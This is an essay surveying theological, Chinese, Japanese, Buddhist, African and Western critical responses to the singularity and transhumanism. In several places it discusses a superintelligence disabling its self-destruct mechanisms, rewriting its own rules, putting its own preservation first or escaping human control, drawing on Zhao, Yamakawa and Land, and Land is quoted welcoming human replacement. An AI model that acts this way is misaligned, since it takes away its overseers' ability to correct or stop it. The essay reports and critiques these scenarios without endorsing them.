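The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, accepts part of the transhumanist hope in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). It grants that the wish to surpass oneself belongs to human nature, and recalls that Dante coined the word *transumanar* for passing beyond the human in Paradise. But the Commission holds that people become more than human through the gift of God's grace, while transhumanists hope to do so by technical means. It suspects that an attempt to reach a superhuman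 phase would lead to a "subhuman" one.

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis approved, warns that people who turn to AI as a being greater than themselves risk idolatry, making it a substitute for God. It suggests that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can speak, or at least seems to. Since humans make AI, the note argues, these people would in fact be worshipping humanity.

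This is an objection to worshipping AI, not to the forecasts. People could build a superintelligence without worshipping it, or worship a much weaker machine. The Vatican calls superintelligence hypothetical but doesn't argue that machines could never outperform people. It thinks the danger of AI destroying humanity "demands serious attention", although it regards misuse by malicious people as more pressing.

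Both documents also object to contempt for the body. The ancient Gnostics believed that secret knowledge could free the soul from the prison of the material world. The Commission sees a new Gnosticism in the wish to free people from their bodies, their communities and their history. This criticism fits people who hope to live on as software, but it fits less well those who want medicine to keep their bodies healthy for centuries, and who might seem to value the body too much. The Commission also worries that an enhanced elite would regard everyone else as a primitive humanity with no future.

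The two documents use "posthumanism" differently. *Antiqua et nova* uses it for the belief that technology will change people until they are no longer human. The Commission mainly means critical posthumanism, which denies that humans are special. However, the Commission also says that posthumanists dream of an evolutionary leap.

Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it in May 2026, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the rights of workers in the industrial age. Leo XIV had already called AI another industrial revolution, and by choosing that date he presented AI as a question of justice and labour as much as of theology.

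Some Orthodox opposition is harsher. The Russian historian Olga Chetverikova, who writes from an Orthodox standpoint, traces transhumanism to Gnosticism and the occult and treats it as a project of a global elite. The Commission makes a similar comparison to Gnosticism but doesn't allege a conspiracy. Geraci and Robinson cite Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish philosophy, as an influential critic of posthuman promises. They also cite the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who noted that digital technology may offer some of what religions promise, but that advocates of posthumanity contradict most of what Christians mean by transcendence.

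### Adler's test for the soul

A thinking machine might threaten religion even if nobody worshipped it. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler argued in *Intellect* (1990) that the brain is necessary for human thought but not sufficient. People think in general concepts, such as "triangle", while every material thing is a particular thing. Adler concluded that no material organ could hold a concept, so the intellect must be immaterial. But he accepted that a machine could prove him wrong:

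1. The machine has only material parts.
2. If it does everything that human minds do, then material parts are enough for all of it.
3. So there is no need for an immaterial factor to explain what human minds do.

Adler thought no machine would ever do this. The question is less hypothetical now that programs write about triangles in general and prove new theorems about them.

A believer can deny that any machine thinks, whatever it does. The Vatican holds that even if a future AI seemed truly intelligent, its intelligence would remain "functional", while human intelligence belongs to the whole living person. Because no machine's success could count against the soul on this view, a machine's failures can't count in its favour, so the Vatican can't draw support from its remark that AI does not currently replicate moral discernment.

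Alternatively, the believer can accept that the machine thinks but deny that people think in the same way. Aeroplanes fly without feathers, but that doesn't prove that birds have none. This reply is logically sound, since step 3 is only that the immaterial factor isn't needed as an explanation, not that it doesn't exist. However, Adler believed in that factor because he thought matter alone couldn't produce thought, and a thinking machine would remove that reason.

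The Commission's account of the soul offers another response. Following Aristotle and Aquinas, it describes the soul as the form of the body, which organizes matter into one living being. Because such a soul isn't an extra part of the brain's machinery, finding no gap for it to fill doesn't count against it. The claim that this form survives death still needs defending, and the Commission bases it on faith in the resurrection. Human dignity doesn't depend on the outcome either, because the Vatican attributes it to people as creatures of God, including those who are unconscious or not yet born.

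Alan Turing suggested a fourth answer in 1950, when he replied to the objection that only beings with souls can think. He argued that parents don't make their children's souls, and that God could just as well give a soul to a machine. If God did, the machine wouldn't be purely material and step 1 would be false. But no observer could tell whether the machine had a soul, so Adler's test could never produce a result.

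A Patheos blogger worries in *Do you believe in the Singularity?* that if the soul is only sophisticated programming, believing that it continues after death would be foolish. Tipler and Steinhart draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise, because a program, unlike a brain, can run again on another machine.

### Is belief in the singularity a faith?

The historian David Noble traced the link between technology and salvation back more than a thousand years in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). In his account, medieval monks began to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost, and later engineers inherited this hope, though many of them were no longer religious. Noble thought this hope explained why AI researchers dreamed of a mind without a body. He also thought technology served human needs badly because its makers were pursuing something else.

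Robert Geraci coined the term "Apocalyptic AI" for the pop-science claims of Moravec and Kurzweil, which he thinks take their structure from Jewish and Christian writings such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. In both, people feel alienated from a divided world, expect a perfect new one, and hope to live in it with purified bodies. Paul calls the purified body a "spiritual body", and Moravec imagines it as a machine or software.

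Cole-Turner (2012), a theologian, compares Kurzweil with popular American Christianity, especially the writer Hal Lindsey, who expected Christ to carry believers up to heaven within a generation. The machine-learning blog post *Future of AI 5* (2016) is more mocking, referring to the prophets of "Singularism" and their Day of Judgment.

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) classify people who believe in weighty, unseen things, such as miracles, by what supports their belief. Rationalists have an argument, empiricists have observations, and fideists have only faith. They find neither argument nor observation behind belief in the singularity, so they call its believers fideists. In the full version, written with Paul Bello, they add that this doesn't mean the singularity won't happen.

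"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" objects that Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, isn't certain, because human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer. But that possibility doesn't make the premise improbable, and Chalmers never said it was certain. Vinge replied that pure rationalism isn't much use outside mathematics, and that planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for milestones. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper pointed out that Bringsjord admits there are arguments for the singularity, since he sets out to debunk them, and that someone with a bad argument is mistaken but not a fideist.

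The Bringsjords made a stronger objection when they complained that nobody had said how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. Genewein and colleagues have since defined superhuman intelligence in terms of groups of experts. The Bringsjords also proposed a milestone, a program that can write programs from a mathematical description of a simple function. Language models now do this routinely, so critics can no longer accuse believers of having no observations at all, though this doesn't prove that a singularity is coming.

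Noble, Geraci and Cole-Turner may be right about the likeness to religion, but the forecast could still be true, because an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is correct. The novelist Charlie Stross traced transhumanism to Fedorov. In the LessWrong thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a commenter with little sympathy for transhumanism called this guilt by association, and another added that the ancestry matters only if modern transhumanists share some particular mistake of Fedorov's. Chalmers's argument includes no claims about heaven or resurrection, and anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise.

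The singularity's likeness to religious belief helps to explain its appeal. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski hold that much of human culture is a defence against the fear of death, and a promise of endless life through software would serve as one. The likeness may also explain why people combine independent claims. Superintelligence, immortality and a just society could each arrive without the others, but a reader who knows the Book of Revelation will expect them together.

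A forecast therefore deserves more suspicion when it matches the forecaster's hopes, and this is easiest to check with dates. Lindsey counted about forty years from the founding of Israel in 1948, which put the end around 1988, within the lifetime of most of his readers. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, expects medicine to start extending life expectancy faster than people age by around 2030, when he would be 82.

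## Readings from Asian and African philosophy

Noble and Geraci traced the hope for a singularity to Jewish and Christian sources. Many philosophers who draw on other traditions see the singularity differently, but they also disagree with one another, sometimes within a single book.

### Zhao Tingyang on a change in existence

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher in Beijing, is best known for his political theory. *The Bostrom of China*, a ChinAI newsletter article on one of his essays, compares him to Bostrom because he treats superintelligence as an existential risk. Zhao distinguishes this risk from nearer-term concerns such as unemployment and AI weapons.

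Zhao distinguishes improving a thing from turning it into a higher kind of being. Many fish and reptiles have evolved to do what they do almost perfectly, but they are still fish and reptiles. Machines could likewise improve for a very long time without reaching the singularity, which Zhao thinks happens only when a machine becomes aware of itself and can question its own rules. On this view, Kurzweil cannot predict the singularity by extending a trend.

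Zhao doubts that present computers can take this step by themselves. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, follows rules that someone fixed in advance, and he thinks it can't examine them. He expects a machine asked for the last digit of pi to calculate forever, while a person would see that the question can't be answered. This part of his argument is weak, because computer scientists have known since the 1930s that a program can take its own description as input and work on it, and today's chatbots answer that pi has no last digit. Zhao could still say that such programs have no inner awareness, but then he needs another reason to think they can't revise their own rules.

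*The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou's review of Zhao's 2022 book, reports that Zhao fears "de-existence", in which the existence of AI endangers that of humanity. A machine with a will of its own could rewrite its programs and society's norms to suit itself. Zhao thinks that even under a kind machine, people would live on as its subjects and lose the power to decide what their own existence is for.

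Zhao thinks that giving a superintelligence good values, as many Western researchers hope to do, would make it more dangerous, because people fight over values and a machine that had them would look down on anyone who didn't share them. He thinks it might also delete any moral code that restricted its freedom. He would prefer a mind with no desires, and recalls the Monkey King of the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, who stopped being a threat only when he became a Buddha. But a machine with no desires would have no reason to help anybody. Zhao's worry about the moral code also assumes that the machine already desires freedom.

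Zhao also holds that a machine without self-awareness stays under human control, however capable it is. Ilyenkov's example of the market economy counts against this, because the market has no awareness and nobody fully controls it.

Zhou reports that Zhao wants self-destruct mechanisms in any superintelligence. Zhao himself admits that a clever enough machine might disable them, and concludes that the only sure protection is not to build AI that can reflect on itself. He bases this limit on *shengsheng*, an idea from the ancient *Book of Changes*. He interprets it as the continuation of life, and thinks everything people make should serve that end. Since no country could enforce the limit alone, he looks to *Tianxia* ("all under heaven"), his proposal for a political system that includes everyone in the world.

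Other Chinese philosophers also reject the word "stage". Yang Qingfeng (2025), writing in *Social Sciences in China*, describes superintelligence as a break with earlier AI, which was a tool. In Yang's account, a superintelligence would act for itself and be a subject of knowledge in its own right.

### Confucian and Daoist arguments in Bing Song's volume

Zhao also contributed to *Intelligence and Wisdom: Artificial Intelligence Meets Chinese Philosophers* (2021), edited by Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute's China Center. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song argues that parts of Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help to explain why some Chinese philosophers worry less about AI than Western philosophers do. In Song's view, none of these traditions puts humans at the top of the universe or sets them against nature, so a more capable being would be less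 of a shock.

Not all of the Confucian contributors share this calm. Li Chenyang thinks that AI will end humanity's claim to be special, which Copernicus and Darwin had already damaged. In his view, people should not mourn this claim, because they never found the unique essence they were looking for. He places AI within Confucian "graded love", under which people should feel affection for their family, care for other people and carefully appreciate things. He regards a simple robot as a thing to appreciate, but thinks a machine that makes moral decisions could deserve some of the care that people owe one another, without becoming their equal. Li contrasts this with Kant's ethics, in which a being has full moral standing if it is rational and none if it is not.

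Li draws two designs for a moral machine from the ancient Confucians Mencius and Xunzi. Mencius held that people are born with the beginnings of compassion, so they are alarmed when they see a child about to fall into a well. A machine on this model would have an overriding aversion to doing harm. Xunzi thought that people are bad by nature and become good by learning social rules, so a machine on his model would follow rules. Li recommends the first design for robots that care for patients and the second for many other uses. He also sees a problem for Confucianism. Confucians honour people for what they have learned through long effort, and that would mean less if anyone could connect their brain to a store of knowledge.

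Gan Chunsong is much more worried than Li. He fears that conscious robots would choose their own goals and use their greater strength to pursue them. He also fears that biotechnology would change how people have children and so weaken the family, on which Confucian society rests. If conscious machines are unavoidable, he wants them to be capable of family affection, whereas Zhao wants a machine with no emotions. Both are guessing about a mind that nobody has built, but their disagreement shows that "Chinese philosophy" gives little guidance on how to design it.

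The American philosopher Stephen Angle, who also writes as a Confucian, sees a more modest use for AI, which could help people notice and correct their moral failings.

The Daoist contributors ask how AI would affect a person's relation to the Dao, the "way" that all things follow. Robin Wang thinks AI is welcome if it brings people closer to the Dao and unwelcome if it cuts them off from nature. In a later essay, *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human*, Wang (2026) starts from a line in the Daoist classic the *Daodejing*, "The bright Dao appears dim". Wang takes this to mean that the deepest things do not look brilliant, and on this view a machine's dazzling performance is not a sign of wisdom.

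Gai Fei, the most hopeful contributor, draws on religious Daoism, whose followers have long sought immortality. She suggests that a superintelligence could help people transcend their limits and might itself become a Daoist immortal, a "digital celestial". This is close to what Kurzweil hopes for, so such hopes don't depend on a Jewish or Christian background. Her view also differs from Wang's, so there is no single Daoist view of the singularity.

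Some Chinese philosophers make little use of the classics. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma argue that AI could be conscious, based on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. They also use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI could live in harmony. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, contributed an essay on a harmonious society of humans and AI to the Chinese edition of Song's book. He nevertheless favors a cautious pace. In *Superintelligence development*, an interview whose headline continues "Better slow than sorry", Zeng and Peng (2026) argue for safety.

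### Yuk Hui's many technologies

Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, questions the idea, which most of these writers accept, that humanity has one technological future. He starts from the concept of cosmotechnics, which he defines in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017) as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities". A culture's ways of making and doing things connect its picture of how the universe is ordered with its picture of how people ought to live in it. Hui and Gardels give medicine as an example in *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*. Modern Western medicine treats the body as a mechanism, while traditional Chinese medicine tries to restore harmony within it and describes it in the same terms as the cosmos, such as yin and yang.

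Hui then considers the claim that technology is universal, because people everywhere use tools to extend their memory and organs. Against this he sets the claim that technology isn't universal, because a culture's picture of the cosmos makes some technologies possible and restrains others. He develops the second claim and concludes that there have always been many cosmotechnics rather than a single technology.

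Today there seems to be only one technological tradition. Hui's explanation is that Western powers used superior technology to defeat China and other Asian civilizations. Chinese modernizers then adopted that technology, together with the idea that tools exist to master nature. Hui calls the singularity "quintessentially Western" because he thinks Kurzweil, in extending the history of computing into the future of the human race, is extending the history of one tradition that displaced the others.

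The link to Hegel and cybernetics is recursion. In a simple machine, one part pushes the next and the motion ends there. In a recursive process, the result of each step feeds back into the next, as when a thermostat measures the warmth its own heater has produced. Hui describes this as a "looping movement of returning to itself in order to determine itself". Such a process can also use accidents, for example when a draught from an open window changes the temperature and the thermostat responds.

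e-flux's *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*, an interview with Hui, traces this idea in his work from Kant to Hegel, whose logic he thinks anticipated cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of feedback and control. In Hegel, mind meets something foreign, comes to understand it as part of a larger whole, and returns to itself enriched. Cybernetic machines do something similar when they learn from whatever disturbs them, so the old contrast between living organisms and dead mechanisms no longer protects human thought from comparison with machines.

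Hui warns that a global technical system able to absorb whatever it meets would absorb other traditions too, as data or as local variations, until no other way of living with technology was left. This singularity differs from Good's because it requires no machine more intelligent than people. Hui's argument depends on reading Hegel's system as closed, whereas the philosopher Karen Ng reads Hegel's logic as open-ended.

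Hui proposes instead to "fragment the world according to difference". He wants people in different places to take up modern technology from within their own ways of thinking and develop it in different directions. He does not propose a return to tradition, because he thinks modern technology has changed it too much to restore.

The journalist Nathan Gardels pressed Hui on what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like, remarking that its main results so far seemed to be "CRISPR babies and the surveillance state". Hui answered that better algorithms for China's social credit system, or better 5G, would only add to the existing technological culture. He wants a new framework for what the West calls progress. But he did not describe any machine it would produce, so it is hard to tell how different the technology would be.

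One can therefore object that traditions change what people do with machines but not what machines can do. In the eleventh century the Chinese official Su Song designed a clock tower driven by a waterwheel, and it would have kept the same time whatever its builder believed about the cosmos. Likewise, a program that can design a better program could do so regardless of its makers' beliefs, so Hui's history does not affect Chalmers's premises about machines.

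Hui can reply that traditions influence which machines people build. Chalmers allows for this, since he counts a lack of will among his defeaters. But if superintelligence is possible, a single group that wants it could be enough to build it, and a fragmented world would find it harder to stop that group. Zhao's *Tianxia* is meant to stop such a group, but it requires the kind of global unity that Hui distrusts.

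### Nishigaki and singularity studies in Japan

The Japanese information scientist Toru Nishigaki also regards the singularity as a Western idea, but he traces it to religion. The subtitle of his book *AI genron* ("Principles of AI", 2018) means "God's rule and human freedom". According to the review *Nishigaki, Toru, AI genron*, he contrasts living things with machines, criticizes AI research for its naive realism, and then looks for the source of transhumanism in Jewish and Christian monotheism.

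Naive realism is the belief that the world is as it appears and is the same for every observer. Nishigaki thinks living things don't know the world in this way. An animal makes its own distinctions according to what matters for its survival, whereas a machine works with rules and categories that people have given it. To imagine a machine that surpasses all human knowledge, one has to suppose there is a complete and correct view of the world for it to approach. Monotheists attribute such a view to God, who stands outside the world and sees all of it, so on this argument the singularity puts a machine in God's place.

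This explains well why some people talk about superintelligence as if it would know everything. It is a weaker argument against the forecast, because Genewein and colleagues require only that a machine outperform large groups of experts, who don't have a complete view of the world either. Mantatov and Tutubalin also believe in one objective reality, and they base that belief on materialism without God.

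Other Japanese researchers study the singularity as something that could happen. In *Large Language Models*, Ishizaki and Sugiyama, of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, ask whether language models could be an extendible method in Chalmers's sense. They suggest that a model's maximum coding ability depends roughly on its size, the data it starts from and the format of the prompts that reward it for improving itself. If that maximum is high enough for the model to teach itself to code without help, the method becomes extendible. They argue that a population of self-improving models could grow faster than exponentially, whereas ordinary malicious software spreads along an S-curve as it runs out of computers to infect. Such growth would require the population to keep growing and the models to keep improving, which they assume without establishing.

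In *The Age of Superintelligence*, Ishizaki and Sugiyama expect that if people achieve superintelligence safely, society will first pass into a "broken communism", in which people's rights no longer depend on the capitalist system.

The AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa is less confident about safety. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* examines how humanity could survive alongside a superintelligence that puts its own preservation first. Yamakawa treats the loss of human control as a risk that people must accept and prepare for, whereas Zhao considers it a reason not to build such a machine.

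### Buddhist accounts of care and the self

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), the Buddhist scholar Thomas Doctor, the biologist Michael Levin and their colleagues propose a measure of intelligence that would apply to cells, animals and machines. It is based on how far an agent's concerns reach in space and time, a range they call its "cognitive light cone". A bacterium responds to the sugar around it now and a moment ago. A dog cares about its territory and its companions, but not about what happens next month in another town. A person can worry about the climate a century after their own death.

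Doctor and colleagues define care as an agent's concern to close the gap between how things are and how they should be. As care reaches further, the agent has more problems to solve and needs more intelligence to solve them. The limit of care is the vow of the bodhisattva, a figure in Mahayana Buddhism who promises to seek awakening for the sake of every living being. Because the vow has no boundary in space or time, Doctor and colleagues recommend it as a design principle for AI.

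If Doctor and colleagues are right, the most intelligent machine would also be the most compassionate, as Mantatov and Tutubalin's alliance requires. But a goal can be far-reaching without being compassionate. A machine with the goal of turning the whole galaxy into computronium would have an enormous light cone. Doctor and colleagues discuss a similar case, the demon Māra, whose interest also extends to all living beings but who wants to keep them as they are. They consider his aim more limited than the bodhisattva's, which never runs out of things to improve. That may separate Māra from the bodhisattva, but the machine might never run out of work either. The measure also gives a strange result for skill, since a chess program plays superbly even though its goals don't extend beyond the board.

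Buddhist texts pose a problem for people who hope to survive as software. In the *Questions of King Milinda*, the monk Nāgasena denies that a person has a permanent self that passes from one life to the next. He compares rebirth to lighting one lamp from another, where the second flame depends on the first but nothing travels across. An upload would be like the second lamp. This weakens the common objection that an upload would lack the original's real self, since the original never had one, but it also weakens the hope of surviving by uploading. Western theories of personal identity have similar consequences. The sociologist James Hughes, a Buddhist and transhumanist, accepts that there is no self to save and argues that enhancement will make it harder for people to believe in a continuous self.

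Liu Fenghe, who writes from a Buddhist standpoint in Song's volume, denies that machines could ever be conscious. He holds that consciousness arises only from Being, the ground of everything that exists, and that one product of Being cannot create consciousness in another. But on his account machines are also manifestations of Being, so he needs a further reason why consciousness could not arise in them. He thinks people would do better to seek their own enlightenment than to argue about which values to give a machine.

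### Ubuntu and relational personhood

Several African philosophers hold that a human being becomes a person through relations with others. The southern African term for this outlook is *ubuntu*, often expressed in the saying "a person is a person through other persons". In 1984, the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued for a strong version, in which personhood comes in degrees and people acquire it by taking on duties in a community, but can fail to do so. In his view, the dead remain persons while their relatives still remember them by name.

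Personhood in this sense doesn't increase with memory, speed or lifespan. An enhanced man who could outthink everyone he knew but neglected his obligations to them would be less of a person than his unenhanced neighbours. Transhumanists usually describe the posthuman by listing capacities, which on Menkiti's account leaves out what matters most. *Personhood in a Transhumanist Context* (2018), by Menkiti's compatriot Ademola Fayemi, offers an "Afrofuturistic" account of personhood for a world of technologically altered people. Fayemi and Cornelius Ewuoso later drew on African humanism to ask how people could pursue the transhumanist vision without endangering humanity, so neither rejects enhancement as such.

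Sabelo Mhlambi applied *ubuntu* to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). He argues that AI research inherited a Western view of the person as a rational individual, and that Europeans used this view to deny full personhood to women and colonized peoples. He thinks systems built on this view reproduce the same exclusions while seeming neutral. If so, a superintelligence defined only by its success at tasks could be an extreme version of an ideal that has already done harm.

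Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, argues in *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility* (2021) that an advanced system which always produced the greatest total benefit would fail to respect human dignity, the rights of groups, and the special duties people have to their families. Another of his reasons concerns self-sacrifice. Suppose a mother can give up something worth 10 units of well-being to her so that her son gains 8. The total falls by 2, so a machine that maximized the total would have to discourage her, though many people would admire what she did.

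One difficulty for relational accounts is that if the community makes someone a person, it might also refuse to. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected that Menkiti gives the community too much power, and that people have a capacity for moral choice that no community grants them. Machines make the question harder, because a superintelligence that faithfully fulfils its duties to people, and so has a good claim to belong, could look the same from outside as one that is only skilled at making people feel close to it.

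### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes with the Western framings are about facts. Zhao is probably wrong about whether a computer can examine and revise its own rules. Liu's denial that machines could be conscious is also a factual claim, though there is no agreed test for machine consciousness. The link Doctor and colleagues draw between intelligence and care is partly factual, because researchers could check whether more capable systems show more concern for others. Hui's claim that different traditions would have produced different technologies is about history, and hard to test now that one technological culture has spread almost everywhere.

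Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Zhao objects to living under a superintelligence even if it rules kindly, whereas Gai would welcome its help. Menkiti and Metz value relationships that no increase in individual ability can replace. A Buddhist and a transhumanist could agree on what uploading does to a brain's information and still disagree about whether endless survival is worth wanting. Nishigaki's argument is also mainly of this kind, because it gives people a reason not to treat a machine as a god, however capable it becomes.

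## Critics who see an ideology rather than a stage

Hui thinks that talk of the singularity falsely presents one tradition's history as everyone's future. Many Western critics also think the idea reveals more about the present than about the future. Philosophers of technology and critical posthumanists object to the view of nature and mind behind it, while political critics ask who profits from the story. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the idea misdescribes how any technology changes a society. Because these criticisms differ, a machine that proves theorems can weaken one of them without affecting the others.

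### Nature and people as stock

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger argued that modern technology is a way of seeing everything as stock to be used, and not just a collection of tools. To the engineers of a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, the river is a supply of water pressure, whereas an old wooden bridge joins the banks and leaves the river as it was. Heidegger called such stock *Bestand*, often translated as "standing reserve", and the outlook that produces it *Gestell*, or "enframing". An airliner waiting on a runway is also stock, because it stands there only to guarantee transport. He thought people were becoming stock too, and cited the expression "human resources". He saw a danger that they would not notice, because they would think of themselves as lords of the earth.

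Critics who follow Heidegger can apply his critique of technology to AI almost unchanged. Kurzweil's computronium would turn the whole universe into stock for computing. In Bostrom's equation, intelligence is a quantity that grows when someone applies enough "optimization power", and AI companies now sell their models' output by the token, a fragment of a word. Once people treat intelligence as a resource, more of it always seems better, and asking what it is for starts to sound odd. On this reading, the singularity would extend the present age's habit of mind across the universe rather than move beyond it.

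Heidegger's claim that modern technology treats everything as stock describes much of the industry's language well, and better in 2026 than in 1954. But it gives almost no guidance about what to build. In a 1949 lecture, Heidegger said that mechanized farming was "in essence the same" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. A theory in which mechanized farming and death camps share an essence is too coarse to separate a good use of AI from a terrible one. Transhumanists can add that a doctor who uses AI to design a drug treats molecules as stock to help a patient, who is not stock.

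### Information without a body

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles begins *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with a scene from Moravec's *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that does the same job. Once the patient agrees that the program feels no different, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient's mind runs on a computer. Moravec concluded that a person is a pattern and that the rest is "mere jelly".

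Hayles wanted to know how anybody came to find this believable, and her answer is historical. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined the information in a message by how improbable the message is:

information = −log₂(probability)

Under Shannon's definition of information, a message with a probability of one in eight carries three bits, whether it is a love letter or a weather report, and whether it travels by wire or on paper. The definition deliberately ignores meaning and physical form because telephone engineers don't need them. The British physicist Donald MacKay proposed a rival definition that counted the change a message makes in whoever receives it. That was much harder to measure, and Shannon's definition prevailed. Researchers in cybernetics then began to describe people as patterns of information as well. The theory left out the body because that made the calculations easier,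 not because anyone had discovered that minds can exist without one.

Moravec could reasonably reply that his patient never lacks a body, since the program runs on chips, and that he needs to claim only that a pattern can move from one body to another. A questionable history doesn't make that claim false, but it does mean that Shannon's success with telephones is no evidence for it.

Hayles doesn't deny that machines can think in some sense, and in *Unthought* (2017) she attributes cognition to plants and technical systems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 the AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof counts against the view that the most advanced abstract reasoning needs a human body. It doesn't undermine Hayles's position, because her question was whether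 the patient on Moravec's table survives, and the proof has no bearing on that.

Critical posthumanists are also suspicious of transhumanism. Rosi Braidotti begins *The Posthuman* (2013) with Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man, a drawing of a perfectly proportioned male figure. She argues that European thinkers for centuries treated such a man as the measure of humanity, and valued women, colonized peoples and animals less the further they were from him. Braidotti wants to abandon this standard and describe people as dependent on one another, on other species and on machines. Francesca Ferrando, in a 2013 essay on the varieties of posthumanism, calls transhumanism an "ultra-humanism" because it keeps the humanist ideal of man and tries to enhance it.

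If an implant can give a deaf child hearing, a transhumanist asks how much ability it adds and whether a later model could pick up sounds nobody has ever heard. A critical posthumanist asks who decided what normal hearing is, and what will happen to people who use sign language. Both questions are reasonable, and the second is easy to forget when imagining a mind a thousand times better than ours, even though "better" depends on what is measured and who chooses the measure.

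Yet critical posthumanists deny that humans have any special place, so they have given up one of the simplest reasons for objecting if machines do arrive and replace us. Braidotti could answer that she rejects the ranking itself, so putting a machine at the top is no better than putting a man there. That answer is consistent, but it is an objection to domination in general and would apply equally to a superhuman machine and to an unintelligent one with military power.

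### Land's runaway market

Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, accepts the runaway process and doesn't regret the loss of the human. In *Machinic Desire* (1993), he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from its enemy's resources.

Like Ilyenkov and his co-authors, Land starts from an economy in which competition makes firms put their profits into better machines. Nobody needs to want intelligent machinery for its own sake, because each investment pays for itself. In retrospect the sequence seems directed at a goal, though no goal guided it. Ilyenkov wanted people to take back control of this loop of profit and investment. Land thinks that capital is the real agent, that people were only its temporary carriers, and that the loop is worth more than they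 are. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in *Meltdown* (1994).

Even if Land is right about the loop, it doesn't follow that we should welcome it. Viruses are also good at using others' resources to make more of themselves. And the loop runs through customers, courts and governments, any of which can interrupt it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is very short, and Land could say he would expect a company to pause that long and then carry on while its leader warns of the danger. But the decision to delay is hard to explain if capital is the only agent.

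### The missing "if"

Other critics worry less about metaphysics than about where ethicists direct their attention. In *If and Then* (2007), an article about nanotechnology, the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann described a pattern of reasoning that begins with a conditional: if brain implants could one day make people far more intelligent, then society would have to decide who gets them. The discussion moves on to fairness, consent and the rights of people without implants. By the end, people have dropped the "if" and are debating an urgent problem, though no one has shown that such implants are possible. Nordmann thought ethicists who reason this way lend credibility to inventions that don't exist and use up a limited supply of concern on them.

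In *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016), the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi joked that humanity may well be in deep trouble if an ultraintelligent machine appeared, but would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse did. He held that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible", and that worrying about it is a pastime of rich societies. In his account, machines succeed because people rebuild the world around the machines' limits. A dishwasher works because someone designed a box in which a very simple robot can clean dishes without having to stand at a sink and scrub.

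Some conditionals deserve attention, though, even when the "if" is unlikely. *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski published on Idle Words, opens with an example. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety, and Nordmann's complaint would have been a poor reason to skip that work.

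Cegłowski, himself a sceptic, points out that the physicists could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody has laws like that for minds. This weakens Floridi's confidence as much as it weakens the case for alarm. Floridi's "utterly implausible" is an estimate, and it looks less sound now than when he made it. He could say that a proof checker, which tells a program whether each step is valid, is like a dishwasher, an environment built to suit the machine. But people also talk to language models in ordinary sentences about anything they like, and they didn't redesign conversation to make this possible.

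Nordmann's argument has lost some ground for the same reason. When ethicists discussed machines that do original mathematics in 2007, nobody could build one, but now people can. His warning still applies to more remote possibilities, such as uploading and galaxies of computronium, which are as hypothetical as they were then.

### Who gains from the story

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist in Paris, made a more political charge in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017). He compared belief in the singularity to Gnostic religion and described technology executives who warn about AI as pyromaniac firefighters, because they contribute to the danger they warn about. He suspected that the spectacle distracts the public from big companies' takeover of functions that used to belong to states.

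O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that predicting a dangerous superintelligence lets executives present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment, light regulation and decisions in very few hands. In this account, the predictions also draw attention away from people such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates. O'Sullivan's evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentions labour and civil rights but applies its strongest requirements to large models, including future ones trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

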